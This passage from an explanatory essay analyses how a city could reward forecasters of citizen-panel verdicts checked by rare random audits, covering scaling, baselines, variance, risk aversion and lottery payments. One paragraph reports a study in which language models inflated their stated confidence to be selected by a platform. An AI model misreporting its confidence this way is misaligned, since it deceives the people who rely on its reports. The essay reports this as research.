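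The mayor may also want a verdict on a disputed question because the decision matters to her. She could convene a few extra panels and leave them out of the scoring, so that only questions drawn by lottery count toward the rewards.

### Other people's forecasts and a minimum probability

The formula needs an estimate of m. Taking it from the forecaster's own report would be convenient but could encourage lying, because the division protects only the average reward. With the band from 0.3 to 0.7, an honest forecast of 0.8 has a 2 percent chance of paying out, either $48 or $18. A forecast of 0.7 has a 10 percent chance of paying out, either $9.10 or $5.10. By lying, the forecaster gives up a cent on average for a much less risky reward, which some people would prefer.

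She may also care whether a panel meets at all. Reporting 0.7 raises the chance of a panel by 8 percentage points, so lying is worthwhile if she values a panel at more than 12.5 cents. A campaigner who wants publicity for the traffic charge would surely value one at more than that.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar temptation. Several language models each report their confidence in a piece of work, and a platform selects those that report the highest. Under a quadratic score, a small exaggeration lowers the score by only its square, while selection brings a fixed benefit, so a model just below the cutoff gains by exaggerating. In the experiment, the models raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.218 when selection was the only reward. A quadratic score reduced this to 0.070, but about half of the models that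 could cross the cutoff by exaggerating still did so. The edge of an audit band is also a cutoff, so it can create a similar incentive for forecasters who want a panel or want to avoid one.

In the scheme Zhou and colleagues propose, the platform therefore sets each audit probability from public information available before anyone reports. For endorsement forecasts, this information could include opinion polls or an earlier round of forecasts. An organiser who wants to use current forecasts could split the forecasters into two groups and use each group's forecasts to set the audit probabilities for the other. A panel would meet if either group's draw selected the question, but each group's payment would depend only on its own draw. This requires some extra panels, though fewer if both draws use the same random number.

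Rewards still need to be divided by the audit probability when that probability is based on other people's forecasts. A forecaster can't influence the probability, but if panels are less likely to endorse the questions on which the other forecasters disagree, the audit is still related to the likely verdict. Unadjusted rewards would then distort her forecast, as they did with the proposals that drew protests.

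The organiser also needs a minimum audit probability for every question. When she pays for improvement on a reference forecast, the formula assigns almost no audits to questions on which everyone agrees. Forecasters could then all copy the same misleading poll and almost never be found out. A minimum also keeps the payments affordable. Chen and colleagues calculate the lowest affordable probability by dividing the largest unscaled payment by the budget. If a score can reach $1 and the city will pay at most $50 for one forecast, the minimum is 2 percent.

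For 1,000 questions, that minimum uses all 20 panels, leaving none to direct at doubtful forecasts. A minimum of 1 percent leaves ten panels for the organiser to direct as she likes, but raises the largest payment to $100. If she reserved only a tenth of the budget for the minimum, as Zhang and colleagues did, each question would be guaranteed only a 0.2 percent chance, and the largest payment could reach $500.

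### Hearing only the disputes that people will bet on

Another proposal uses bets instead of a lottery. Alice and Bob disagree about the minimum wage, and both want to persuade Judy, who could judge their arguments if she spent long enough on them. They can bet on what she would conclude. If only one of them is willing to bet, Judy treats the matter as settled and saves her time.

Suppose each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning. Each will then accept a bet that risks $3 to win $2. Judy takes both bets, collects $3 from the loser, pays $2 to the winner and keeps $1 whatever she decides. If hearing the arguments takes $100 worth of her time, she raises the stakes until each side risks $300 to win $200. If both still accept, she hears the case, and the $100 she keeps covers her time. If one backs down, she can use the odds at which both would bet to estimate what she would have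 concluded.

Alice's endorsement forecast is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4. Judy's profit is the gap between their forecasts times the $500 that the winner collects. If the forecasts were 0.80 and 0.78, the winner would have to collect $5,000 for Judy's profit to cover an hour worth $100. A panel of residents costs far more than an hour of one person's time. If it cost $20,000, the winner would have to collect $100,000 even with the wide gap between 0.6 and 0.4. The method therefore suits a single judge and many small disputes better than a city with a few panels.

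Betting saves a great deal when the parties can afford the stakes. Judy hears only the arguments they can't settle between themselves, and the people who disagree pay for the hearing. Alice and Bob also have a reason to do more research or consult an expert first, because Judy profits from their disagreement at their expense. They can also bet on parts of the argument, such as whether a summary of a particular study is fair, so that Judy checks only the few steps still in dispute.

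But an error that all forecasters share produces no bets. If Alice and Bob both expect Judy to endorse a claim with probability 0.9, but she would endorse such claims only half the time, neither will bet against the other and Judy will never hear the case. She could go on using 0.9 for years. An outsider who noticed the error could bet against them both, if the rules let anyone join and the outsider could afford the stakes. When nobody notices, only an audit that doesn't depend on disagreement can reveal the error. So a judge who settled most disputes through bets could still hear the arguments on a few undisputed claims drawn at random.

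## How much the rewards vary, and how many audits it takes to tell good forecasters from bad

With 20 panels instead of 1,000, the forecaster who reports 0.8 on every question still earns $840 on average, but luck has much more effect on her actual pay and on any ranking of forecasters by earnings.

### The variance of a scaled reward

The variance of a scaled reward is, as before, the expected squared score divided by p, minus the square of the expected score. With S for the score and E[...] for an average:

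variance = E[S²]/p − (E[S])²

The forecaster who believes and reports 0.8 scores 96 cents with probability 0.8 and 36 cents with probability 0.2, so E[S²] = 0.7632 and (E[S])² = 0.7056. If every question has a panel, the variance is 0.0576 and the standard deviation is 24 cents per question. At an audit probability of 2 percent, the variance is 0.7632/0.02 − 0.7056 = 37.45 and the standard deviation is $6.12.

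If the organiser draws each question independently and the verdicts are independent too, the variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is √1,000 times that of one question. With 1,000 panels, the total's standard deviation is about $8, and the forecaster can be fairly sure of earning between $825 and $855. With audits, it is about $194, so she might earn $450 or $1,230 for the same forecasts.

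### Drawing exactly 20 questions

Most of this luck comes from the number of panels. If a separate lottery decides whether each question goes to a panel, the number of panels averages 20 a year with a standard deviation of 4.4. She earns an average of $42 per panel, so she can expect $588 in a year with 14 panels and $1,092 in a year with 26. Differences in the number of panels account for 92 percent of the variance in her yearly reward, and they don't depend on how well she forecast.

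If the organiser draws exactly 20 questions, the rewards no longer vary with the number of audits. Each question still has a 2 percent chance of being audited, so honest forecasting is still optimal. The forecaster's total reward is now 50 times the sum of 20 scores, and its standard deviation is 50 × 0.24 × √20, or about $54. The city also knows in advance how many panels to book.

The remaining $54 comes from chance in how the 20 verdicts turn out, and it would be larger if the verdicts tended to go the same way. A jump in fuel prices might turn every panel against charges on drivers, for example. If the scores on any two audited questions had a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation would rise from $54 to $91.

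### Paying a baseline on every question

The organiser can also pay something on every question and use the panels only to correct it. This needs an independent reference forecast. Call it q₀, and let b be the score that the forecaster's report r would earn on average if q₀ were the true chance of endorsement:

b = q₀ × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q₀) × [1 − r²]

With A equal to 1 if a panel meets and 0 if it doesn't, the organiser then pays:

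b + (A/p) × (S − b)

If the forecaster's report and the reference are both 0.8, b is 84 cents, and she receives that amount on any question without a panel. If a panel meets and endorses the claim, her score is 12 cents above b. The organiser multiplies the difference by 50 and pays her $6 more. If the panel rejects the claim, her score is 48 cents below b, and the same multiplication means she loses $24.

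This payment is proper because b cancels. As long as the draw is independent of the report and the verdict, A/p averages 1, and:

expected payment = b + (E[S] − b) = E[S]

The cancellation holds even though b depends on the report. Suppose the reference is 0.6 and the forecaster believes 0.8. If she copies the reference, b rises from 72 to 76 cents, but the average correction falls from 12 cents to 4, so she expects 80 cents instead of the 84 she would get by honestly reporting 0.8. The organiser must fix b before the draw and pay it on every question, whether or not the question goes to a panel.

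Adding a baseline can give the forecaster a reason to misreport her belief if she doubts that the panels will be held. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that the city will cancel all the panels and pay only b. Her best report is then 0.7, halfway between her belief of 0.8 and the reference. Without a baseline, the same doubt would weaken her incentive to do research, but her best report would still be 0.8.

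With the quadratic score, S − b simplifies to (2r − 1) × (x − q₀). For an honest forecaster with belief q, the average squared correction before scaling is therefore:

(2q − 1)² × [q(1 − q) + (q − q₀)²]

The last term is the squared error of the reference. The table gives the resulting standard deviations for the forecaster who believes 0.8 on every question.

| How the organiser audits and pays | Standard deviation of the total over 1,000 questions |
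|---|---|
| A panel on every question | $8 |
| 2 percent audits, separate draws, no baseline | $194 |
| Exactly 20 audits, no baseline | $54 |
| Separate draws, reference of 0.8 | $54 |
| Separate draws, reference of 0.5 | $67 |
| Separate draws, reference of 0.2 | $96 |

With separate draws, even a poor reference is better than none for any honest forecaster under the quadratic score. Any b between zero and twice her expected score lowers the variance. Twice her expected score is always at least $1.50, and b can't exceed a dollar.

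If the organiser already draws exactly 20 questions, a baseline reduces the variation in a forecaster's total reward only if it reflects real differences between questions. Suppose a forecaster honestly reports 0.5 on half the questions, scoring 75 cents on each, and is rightly certain about the rest, scoring a dollar on each. With exactly 20 audits, her total still has a standard deviation of about $28, because it depends on how many of the 20 come from each half. An accurate baseline reduces that standard deviation to zero.

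An erratic reference makes the rewards vary more. If it is 0 on half the questions and 1 on the others, with no relation to what panels would say, the standard deviation for the forecaster who believes 0.8 rises from $54 to about $85. An organiser who doubts the reference can replace b with a fraction of b, such as a third. The payment is still proper as long as the organiser chooses the fraction before the draw.

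### Telling an honest 0.8 from a 0.7

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and each question has a true 0.8 chance of endorsement. The first reports 0.8 and the second reports 0.7. The first scores 5 cents more than the second when a panel endorses and 15 cents less when it rejects. She is ahead by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15, or 1 cent, on average, but the gap has a standard deviation of 8 cents.

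After n verdicts, the average gap has a standard error of 8/√n cents, which is about how far luck typically moves it. The true gap of 1 cent equals two standard errors when √n is 16, so the mayor needs 256 verdicts.

With scaled audits at 2 percent and separate draws, the gap per question has a standard deviation of 57 cents. The same calculation gives (2 × 57)², or about 13,000 questions, of which about 260 go to panels. If the organiser fixes the number of audits, 256 audits are enough. The multiplier enlarges the gap and the noise together, so it adds no information about which forecaster is better. If the forecasters answer 2,000 questions instead of 1,000 but the city still convenes 20 panels, the comparison is exactly as uncertain as before.

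A city with 20 panels a year would therefore need about 13 years to separate these two people. After one year, the honest forecaster has a 63 percent chance of being ahead, a 17 percent chance of being tied and a 20 percent chance of being behind. After 256 audits, her chance of being ahead is about 98 percent. Even then, a mayor who acts only on an observed lead of two standard errors would see one only about half the time, and would need about twice as many audits to raise that to 80 percent.

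For other gaps, if the honest forecaster reports the true chance q and the other is off by d, the number of verdicts needed is:

16 × q(1 − q)/d²

Separating 0.8 from 0.5 takes about 29 audits, which the city could complete in a year and a half at twenty panels a year. Separating 0.8 from 0.75 takes 1,024. The city can therefore expose forecasters who do no work, but it can't rank people who are all fairly good.

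All the forecasters should answer the same questions, because the luck of the verdicts then largely cancels when their scores are compared. If the organiser scored these two on separate sets of questions, each would need about 3,300 audits instead of 256.

The number of audits also determines how much money a forecaster needs. For bets like those between Alice and Bob, one rule of thumb is that with N comparable bets, no stake should exceed about 1/√N of the bettor's funds, or chance will play too large a part. This is because the total of N even bets has a standard deviation of √N times the stake. In an audited scheme, N must count only the bets that are settled. With the baseline payment, a rejection costs the forecaster 48 cents before scaling. If she applied the rule to 1,000 bets of 48 cents, she would conclude that $15 is enough, but a single audited rejection would cost her $24 after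 scaling. If she applies it to the 20 audited bets of $24, she finds that she needs about $107.

### Training a language model on rare verdicts

A language model can forecast all 1,000 questions cheaply, so the city might want to train one. In reinforcement learning, each forecast earns a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Researchers already train models this way on news events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model with 14 billion parameters receives −(r − x)², which is the quadratic score minus the fixed dollar. A response without a readable probability gets −1 in one version and −0.25 in another, where −0.25 is the reward that a forecast of 0.5 always earns. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses the same reward on live events over eight consecutive days of training and tests each day's version of the model on the same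 500 questions. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that training on outcomes improves the Brier score, which is the average of (r − x)², by 5 to 10 percent.

These rewards are noisy even when every event has an outcome. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes them as sparse, highly variable, and a weak guide to which of the model's intermediate steps helped. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a lucky guess can earn more than a well-supported forecast. When the true chance is 0.8, a forecast of 1 beats a forecast of 0.8 in four cases out of five. In the fifth case it earns nothing instead of 36 cents, and that loss alone makes it worse on average. At those odds, a model that receives five verdicts has about a one in three chance of receiving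 no rejections.

*Advancing Event Forecasting* also warns that models may drift towards forecasts near 0 or 100 percent after enough passes over the same outcomes, and it suggests stopping training early. The danger is presumably greater with only 20 verdicts to learn from, since the model could memorise them.

Inverse-probability scaling doesn't solve this. On average, scaled rewards change the model in the same direction as a verdict on every question would, but the individual updates are rare and 50 times as large. In some training methods, the multiplier has no effect. *FutureWorld* uses GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times. In its usual form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's spread. Multiplying all the rewards on a question by 50 then changes nothing, and the model learns nothing from a question without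 a panel, because every answer to it earns zero.

Under this method, a baseline payment would mostly teach the model to copy the reference. On the 980 questions without a panel, copying earns the highest b. Large corrections on the other 20 are meant to cancel this incentive, but dividing by the spread shrinks them to ordinary size. An organiser who wants to train on baseline payments therefore needs a method that preserves the size of the rewards.

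*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* covers some work that trains models on tens of thousands of news questions. No city will convene that many panels. It seems more realistic to train the model on outcomes that are cheaper to collect, such as polls, votes and the records of past deliberations, and to keep the audits for testing it.

### Estimating a model's accuracy from the audited questions

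For such a test, the mayor wants the model's average score over all 1,000 questions. The simplest estimate is the inverse-probability mean, which is the model's total scaled payout divided by 1,000, so the earlier numbers still apply. If the true average is 84 cents, the standard error is 19 cents with separate draws and 5 cents with exactly 20 audits.

The difference estimator adds a prediction f of the model's score on every question, including those without a panel. One could get f by asking another language model to play the part of the panel. With N questions in all:

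estimate = average of f over all questions + (1/N) × sum over audited questions of (S − f)/p

This has the same algebra as the baseline payment, with f in place of b. When the predictions come from a machine-learning model, statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference. The audited questions reveal the average error of the predictions, so a biased simulation doesn't bias the estimate.

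Suppose the model reports 0.8 on questions where panels would endorse only 60 percent of the time, and the simulated panel is just as overconfident. The predicted scores then average 84 cents, while the true average is 72. On the audited questions, actual scores fall 12 cents short of the predicted ones on average, and correcting for this gap lowers the estimate to the right level. But with 20 audits, the correction has a standard error of about 6.6 cents, so even an error this large is barely detectable.

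The predictions help more when they track the actual scores more closely from question to question. If their correlation with the actual scores is ρ and there are many more questions than audits, using the predictions well reduces the variance to about 1 − ρ² times what a plain random sample gives.

### What predictions added in recent studies

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 ways of estimating a language model's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, from its results on only 50 of those questions. The study used 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. For each benchmark, it treated some models' results as known and estimated the accuracy of the others. One method was a difference estimator, which predicted a new model's result on each question from the known models' results.

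When the new models resembled the known ones, the plain average of 50 random questions missed the true accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average, and the difference estimator by 3.3. The researchers also treated the weakest half of the models as known and estimated the accuracy of the strongest 30 percent, as the developer of a better model would have to do. The plain average then missed by 4.6 points and the difference estimator by 4.0. With 200 questions instead of 50, the difference estimator improved on the plain average by only 2.3 percent.

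Several other methods did better than the difference estimator on similar models but far worse on stronger ones. The best of them was off by 2.7 points on the similar models and 12.8 on the stronger ones. They fail on the stronger models because they extrapolate from the known models without a correction that keeps their estimates right on average.

The paper concludes that no method beats a random sample of twice the size. Its averages don't quite support this for similar models, where the best method with 50 questions beat the plain average of 100, which missed by 3.3 points. The conclusion holds for stronger models, where no method with 50 questions did as well as the plain average of 100, which missed by 3.1 points.

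Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, reduced the errors further by choosing the most informative questions instead of drawing them at random. But their method, like that of Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, relies on other models' results on every question. Those results are available for a benchmark because it has an answer key, and the expense is in running the new model. Endorsement forecasts are cheap, but no forecaster can be scored on a question that never went to a panel, so the city has no such results to use.

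A language model that imitates the human judges is closer to what a city could use. Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, used one to estimate what share of a shopping site's top four search results are relevant. Human labels on 30 searches gave a standard error of 4.45 percentage points. Adding the model's labels on 60,000 more searches reduced it to 3.50, for about $950. But another table in the paper gives 4.45 for what appears to be the same combination, which would mean no improvement.

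Divekar and Majumder also used the method to choose between two ways of rewriting customers' searches, with 100 searches that people had labelled and 8,400 that they hadn't. The combined estimate was higher for the one that later won a live trial, where it raised daily sales by 4.07 percent, compared with 1.74 percent for the other. The human labels alone would have been enough to make that choice. Under the strict definition of relevance, the winner scored higher on them whether one counted the top one, two or four results, but it scored higher on the combined estimate only for the top four. The loser scored slightly higher on the language model's labels alone.

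Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, derives a formula for how many human ratings such a model can replace. Suppose a study would need 200 human ratings on their own, and a language model's ratings explain 70 percent of the variance in the human ones (ρ² = 0.7). Then 65 human ratings and 2,000 model ratings give the same precision. However many model ratings are added, the study still needs at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 human ones. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations in which useful gains begin at a ρ² of about 0.4, where adding the model's ratings gives the precision of about 1.5 times as many human labels.

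Kim also considers sending human raters more of the items on which the model is unreliable. If ρ² is 0.8 for some items and 0.1 for others, this saves up to 12.9 percent of the human ratings compared with drawing items uniformly at random. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, it saves barely 2 percent. These figures come from formulas and assume that human ratings are a reliable standard.

Poor predictions can make an estimate worse. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, estimated one language model's accuracy on 34 kinds of task, using about 27 graded answers for each, close to the mayor's 20 panels. The inverse-probability mean had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. The difference estimator's error was 10.6 points when they predicted each answer from a single earlier model's record, and 7.4 when they used the share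 of earlier models that had answered the question correctly. Multiplying the predictions by a fraction estimated from the data, as an organiser might shrink a doubtful baseline, reduced the error with the weak predictions to 8.0 points and left the error with the strong ones at 7.4.

Their other data set is closer to human opinion. It contains 68,371 responses from language models, each rated from 1 to 100 for satisfaction by the person who received it. The researchers sampled a tenth of the scores and had a language model predict all of them from the conversations. Its predictions correlated at 0.40 with the real scores and, with tuning, reduced the typical error of the estimates from 2.51 to 2.42 points. Kawano and colleagues also drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analysed them as if they were random. The resulting error didn't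 shrink as the samples grew, and they report that predictions don't correct it. A city that lets complaints decide which forecasts get a panel would have the same problem.

These studies test predictions of right answers, relevant products and immediate reactions, not of judgements that people reached by deliberating. A panel's verdict may be harder to predict than any of these. Suppose panels would endorse half of the city's proposals with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly would explain only 36 percent of the variance in the verdicts, which is below the level at which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* found useful gains. Reaching Kim's 70 percent would require probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08.

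## Risk-averse forecasters in theory and in the laboratory

So far the forecaster has cared only about her average reward. With a 2 percent audit probability, her forecast of 0.8 pays $48 on an audited question if the panel endorses the claim and $18 if it doesn't. Many people dislike that much uncertainty and would accept a lower average to reduce it. They can do so without telling anyone by moving their forecasts towards 0.5, since a forecast of 0.5 pays $37.50 on an audited question whatever the panel decides.

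### How the multiplier pulls forecasts towards one half

Economists describe such a person with a utility function, u, which gives the value she places on having a certain amount of money. If she is risk-averse, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Expected utility theory assumes that she chooses whatever gives her the highest average utility. If she already has w dollars, then under inverse-probability scaling:

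expected utility = (1 − p) × u(w) + p × E[u(w + S/p)]

The first term covers the unaudited case and doesn't depend on her report, so she does best to maximise E[u(w + S/p)]. She would choose the same report if an audit were certain and the organiser still multiplied her score by 1/p. Rarer audits therefore change her report only because they come with larger payments.

A convenient example is u(y) = −exp(−a × y), where a larger a means more aversion to risk and w makes no difference to the choice. Suppose a is 0.02 per dollar. This forecaster hardly minds risk over small sums, since she values an even chance of $1 at 49.75 cents. But she values an even chance of $50 at only $19. With the quadratic score, her best report solves:

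r/(1 − r) = [q/(1 − q)] × exp(−a(2r − 1)/p)

The left side is the odds she reports, and the right side is the odds she believes multiplied by a factor that depends on (2r − 1)/p, the difference in dollars between what she gets after an endorsement and after a rejection. For a belief of 0.8, the best report is about 0.80 if every question has a panel, 0.72 at an audit probability of 2 percent and 0.615 at 0.5 percent. At Buterin's rate of one case in ten thousand it is 0.503, so the mayor would learn almost nothing from the forecast.

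Answering more questions doesn't reduce the distortion, because with this utility function and independent verdicts the forecaster treats each question separately. If the verdicts are positively correlated, she has more at stake and distorts her reports more. In the extreme case where all 20 panels reach the same verdict, she would report 0.53. The baseline payment steadies her total pay but doesn't remove the distortion either. At 2 percent she would still report about 0.72 with a reference forecast of 0.8, and 0.70 with a reference of 0.5.

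Sharing the risk helps. If ten forecasters with the same belief and the same a split every payment equally, their best joint report is 0.79. This fits Abramowicz's expectation that only large firms would stay in audited arbitration.

Leaving the rewards unscaled also solves the problem. No payment then exceeds a dollar, and her best report stays at 0.80 however rare the audits are. But unscaled rewards give her almost no reason to read up on a question. A multiplier of 10 instead of 50 is a compromise. Her best report is then 0.78, and her incentive to read is about a fifth of what full scaling would give someone who doesn't mind risk.

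All these figures depend on *a*. A person with an *a* of 0.02 would take a sure $35 over an even chance of a million dollars. Few people are that cautious, so the formula probably exaggerates the distortion at the largest stakes. Someone with $50,000 in savings who saw each payment as a small addition to that sum might have an *a* of 0.00004. She would report 0.80 if the audit probability were 2 percent, and 0.76 even if it were one in ten thousand.

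If the mayor knew a forecaster's a, she could invert the formula to turn the 0.72 back into 0.8. She could also estimate the correction directly by first having each forecaster report on events with known chances, as Offerman, Sonnemans and others proposed in 2009. This takes extra time and assumes that people distort their forecasts of a panel's verdict in the same way as their reports on events with known chances.

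### Paying in lottery tickets

The organiser can avoid the distortion altogether by paying in chances to win a prize. After an audit, the forecaster wins a fixed prize of M/p dollars with probability S, and otherwise gets nothing. With M at $1 and audits at 2 percent, the prize is $50. Someone who reported 0.8 has a 96 percent chance of winning it if the panel endorses the claim and a 36 percent chance if it doesn't. The city pays the same on average as before. For the forecaster:

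expected utility = u(w) + p × E[S] × [u(w + M/p) − u(w)]

The last bracket is positive for anyone who likes money, and it doesn't depend on the report, so she maximises E[S]. Since the quadratic score is strictly proper, she does this by reporting her true belief. Only two amounts are possible, the prize or nothing, so her report can affect only her chance of winning.

But the incentive still weakens as the prize grows, because $50 is worth less than 50 times as much to her as $1. With the same utility function, the incentive is this fraction of what a risk-neutral forecaster would have:

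[1 − exp(−aM/p)] / (aM/p)

With a = 0.02 and M = $1, the fraction is 0.99 if every question has a panel, 0.63 if 2 percent do, and 0.25 if 0.5 percent do. The table compares the two kinds of payment for this forecaster, using reading that moves her probability from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. The value of the reading is the sure sum she would consider equally good.

| Audit probability | Best report for a belief of 0.8, paid in money | Value of the reading, paid in money | Value of the reading, paid in lottery tickets |
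|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.80 | 9 cents | 9 cents |
| 2 percent | 0.72 | 3.1 cents | 5.7 cents |
| 0.5 percent | 0.615 | 0.2 cents | 2.2 cents |

Tickets therefore keep the reports honest and also preserve more of the incentive to work. A bigger prize can't restore the rest of that incentive. For this utility function, raising E[S] by one unit is worth at most p/a dollars, which is 25 cents at an audit probability of 0.5 percent. The $200 prize already provides 98 percent of that maximum.

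The proof also covers only one question at a time. A forecaster with 20 audited questions can win up to 20 prizes. If panels tend to reject together, she will usually have won few other prizes when a panel rejects. A prize is worth more to her then, so she again has a reason to lower her forecast of 0.8. The organiser can prevent this by drawing one question and offering a single prize on it. To keep the average payment the same, that prize would have to be $1,000, which leaves this forecaster with about a twentieth of the risk-neutral incentive.

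### Students who knew the right answer

*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) gave this kind of payment its current name and compared it with paying money directly. In the experiment, detailed in the working paper *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009), 153 students at Hokkaido University reported the chance that a ball drawn from an urn would have a certain colour. The students knew how many of the 100 balls had each colour, so the researchers knew what an honest report would be.

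After ten unpaid practice rounds, each student played one paid round under each rule. In the money round, the student received 600 yen minus 800 times the squared error. In the lottery round, a computer drew a random number between 0 and 1, and the student won 600 yen if the squared error was below that number and lost 200 yen otherwise. An honest report had the same average payoff in both rounds. The students earned just under $21 on average for about an hour.

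The average squared error was 170 under the money rule and 106 under the lottery rule, measured in squared percentage points. Hossain and Okui report an improvement of 8 percentage points, but that is the square root of the difference between the two averages. The square roots of the averages themselves give typical errors of 13.0 and 10.3 points, an improvement of less than 3 points. For every 10-point rise in the true probability, reports rose by 8.4 points under the money rule and 9.2 under the lottery rule, whereas honest reports would have risen by 10. More risk-averse students gave more cautious reports under the money rule but not under the lottery rule, as the theory predicts.

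Hossain and Okui acknowledge contrary evidence from Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink, who found in 1999 that lottery payments moved people further from risk-neutral behaviour than money did. But Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh reported in *Replication* a near replication in which Hossain and Okui's 2013 results held up.

### When people see the odds

The most troubling evidence about lottery tickets comes from Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told 299 students in Pittsburgh the chance that a computer had picked a red urn rather than a blue one, then asked them to report that chance. Repeating the number gave a student the best chance of winning an $8 prize. In each of the ten rounds, students also made two harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. Payment depended on one guess from each of two rounds, so each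 guess had a one in fifteen chance of counting.

All the students read that an accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw on screen the exact chances of winning for each possible report. In this group, 41.5 percent of reports differed from the true chance the students had just read, compared with 21.7 percent in a group that did not see these figures. When the true chance was not 0.5, the rates were 52.8 percent in the first group and 20.3 percent in the second. More than half of the false reports in the first group lay between the true chance and 0.5.

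The screen showed the quadratic scores from the worked example here. A student who knew that the chance of red was 0.8 could see that reporting 0.7 would lower her chance of winning from 96 to 91 percent if the urn was red, but raise it from 36 to 51 percent if it was blue. Overall, reporting 0.7 lowered her chance of winning from 84 to 83 percent, though the larger gain on the unlikely colour looks attractive. With an $8 prize and a one in fifteen chance of counting, the false report cost her about half a cent on average. In a survey afterwards, some students said they had kept their first guesses at 0.5, or mostly stayed near it, because that gave them a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had picked.

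Several variations suggest that displaying the odds caused the false reports. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any report reduced the share of false reports to 32.5 percent. Another group of students saw no odds beforehand but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. Their share of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two. The researchers also asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of lotteries, without mentioning beliefs, and most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning.

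Risk aversion doesn't explain these false reports. Danz and colleagues measured the students' attitudes to risk separately, and those attitudes didn't predict who gave false reports. They estimated that when the true chance was 0.2 or 0.8, reports moved 29 percent of the way towards 0.5. That would turn a belief of 0.8 into a report of 0.71, almost the same as the 0.72 that the risk-aversion formula gives for scaled money at a 2 percent audit probability. The match is a coincidence, but an organiser who switches to lottery tickets may find that the forecasts don't change much.

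The pull towards the middle also affects beliefs that people form for themselves, which is closer to the position of someone forecasting a panel. In a second experiment, students competed at doing sums and then reported their chances of having come first in a group of four. When they saw no odds, women put their chance 15 points lower than men who had performed equally well. When they saw the odds, the gap was 4 points, which was not statistically significant. A researcher using only the reports made with the odds shown would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident.

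Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, re-analysed the original laboratory data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. Because they recruited no new students, their work makes an error of analysis less likely but doesn't show that the result holds elsewhere. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a newer online study by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, who compared lottery tickets and another theoretically sound method with simply asking people for no reward. The methods with stronger theoretical support didn't always produce better data.

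One response is to tell forecasters less about the odds. When Danz and colleagues told students how the computer would determine the winner but showed them no table of odds, 24.5 percent of reports were false. A city could also leave out the table, truthfully tell forecasters that honest forecasts give the best chance of a prize, and publish the full rule for anyone who wants it. But someone who makes 1,000 forecasts has more reason than a student to work out the odds or find them online.

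Danz and colleagues also suggest asking for less precision. A forecaster could say only which verdict is more likely and win the prize if she is right. She then has no middle option, and a false answer lowers her chance of winning much more unless the two verdicts are nearly equally likely. If she believes the probability of one verdict is 0.8, she has an 80 percent chance of winning with an honest answer and a 20 percent chance with a false one. But the mayor would no longer learn whether the forecaster meant 0.6 or 0.95. The mayor would learn more if the forecaster chose from a few broad ranges, though the incentive to answer honestly would be weaker near the boundaries.

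### Paying for one question drawn at random

Experimenters often have people do many tasks and pay them for only one, drawn at random afterwards. This is close to an audit, and economists have studied when it leaves people's choices undistorted. *Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) proves that it does so under a single assumption about preferences, called statewise monotonicity. This assumes that a person prefers a new set of possible rewards to an old one if the new set gives her something she likes at least as much for every outcome of the draw, and something she likes more for at least one.

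In an audit, each possible draw gives the forecaster a gamble on one panel's verdict, and her forecast for that question determines which gamble. Monotonicity implies that she can't do better than choosing her favourite gamble for every question, so she should answer each question as if it were the only one. This argument doesn't require expected utility theory. Azrieli and colleagues show that, assuming only monotonicity, paying for one random task is essentially the only method that works.

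A forecaster paid in scaled money who would report 0.72 if a single audit were certain will also report 0.72 if the audit is random. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this report is honest, because risk aversion can distort it. Paying in lottery tickets is meant to remove that distortion, and the random draw then adds no new one.

Paying for twenty audits requires a further assumption, because a forecaster who cares about her total pay can use one question to offset another. Azrieli and colleagues call the condition for paying on every task "no complementarities at the top". Roughly, the best choice on each task by itself must also be part of the best combination. A risk-averse forecaster paid in money can violate this condition when the verdicts on a traffic charge and a parking levy are likely to be the same. Paying for only one audited question avoids this problem, but a $1,000 prize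 gives a weak incentive.

Experiments show that people don't always treat tasks separately, even when only one of them will be paid. *Randomize at your own Risk* studied ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. For example, someone might bet on the color of a ball drawn from a bag of red and black balls in unknown proportions. If they know that a fair coin will decide which of two such bets is paid, they can bet on red in one and black in the other, which gives them an even chance of winning whatever the bag contains. The random payment then removes the uncertainty that the researchers wanted to study. About half of the ambiguity-averse participants combined their choices in this way, and the other half judged each choice alone.

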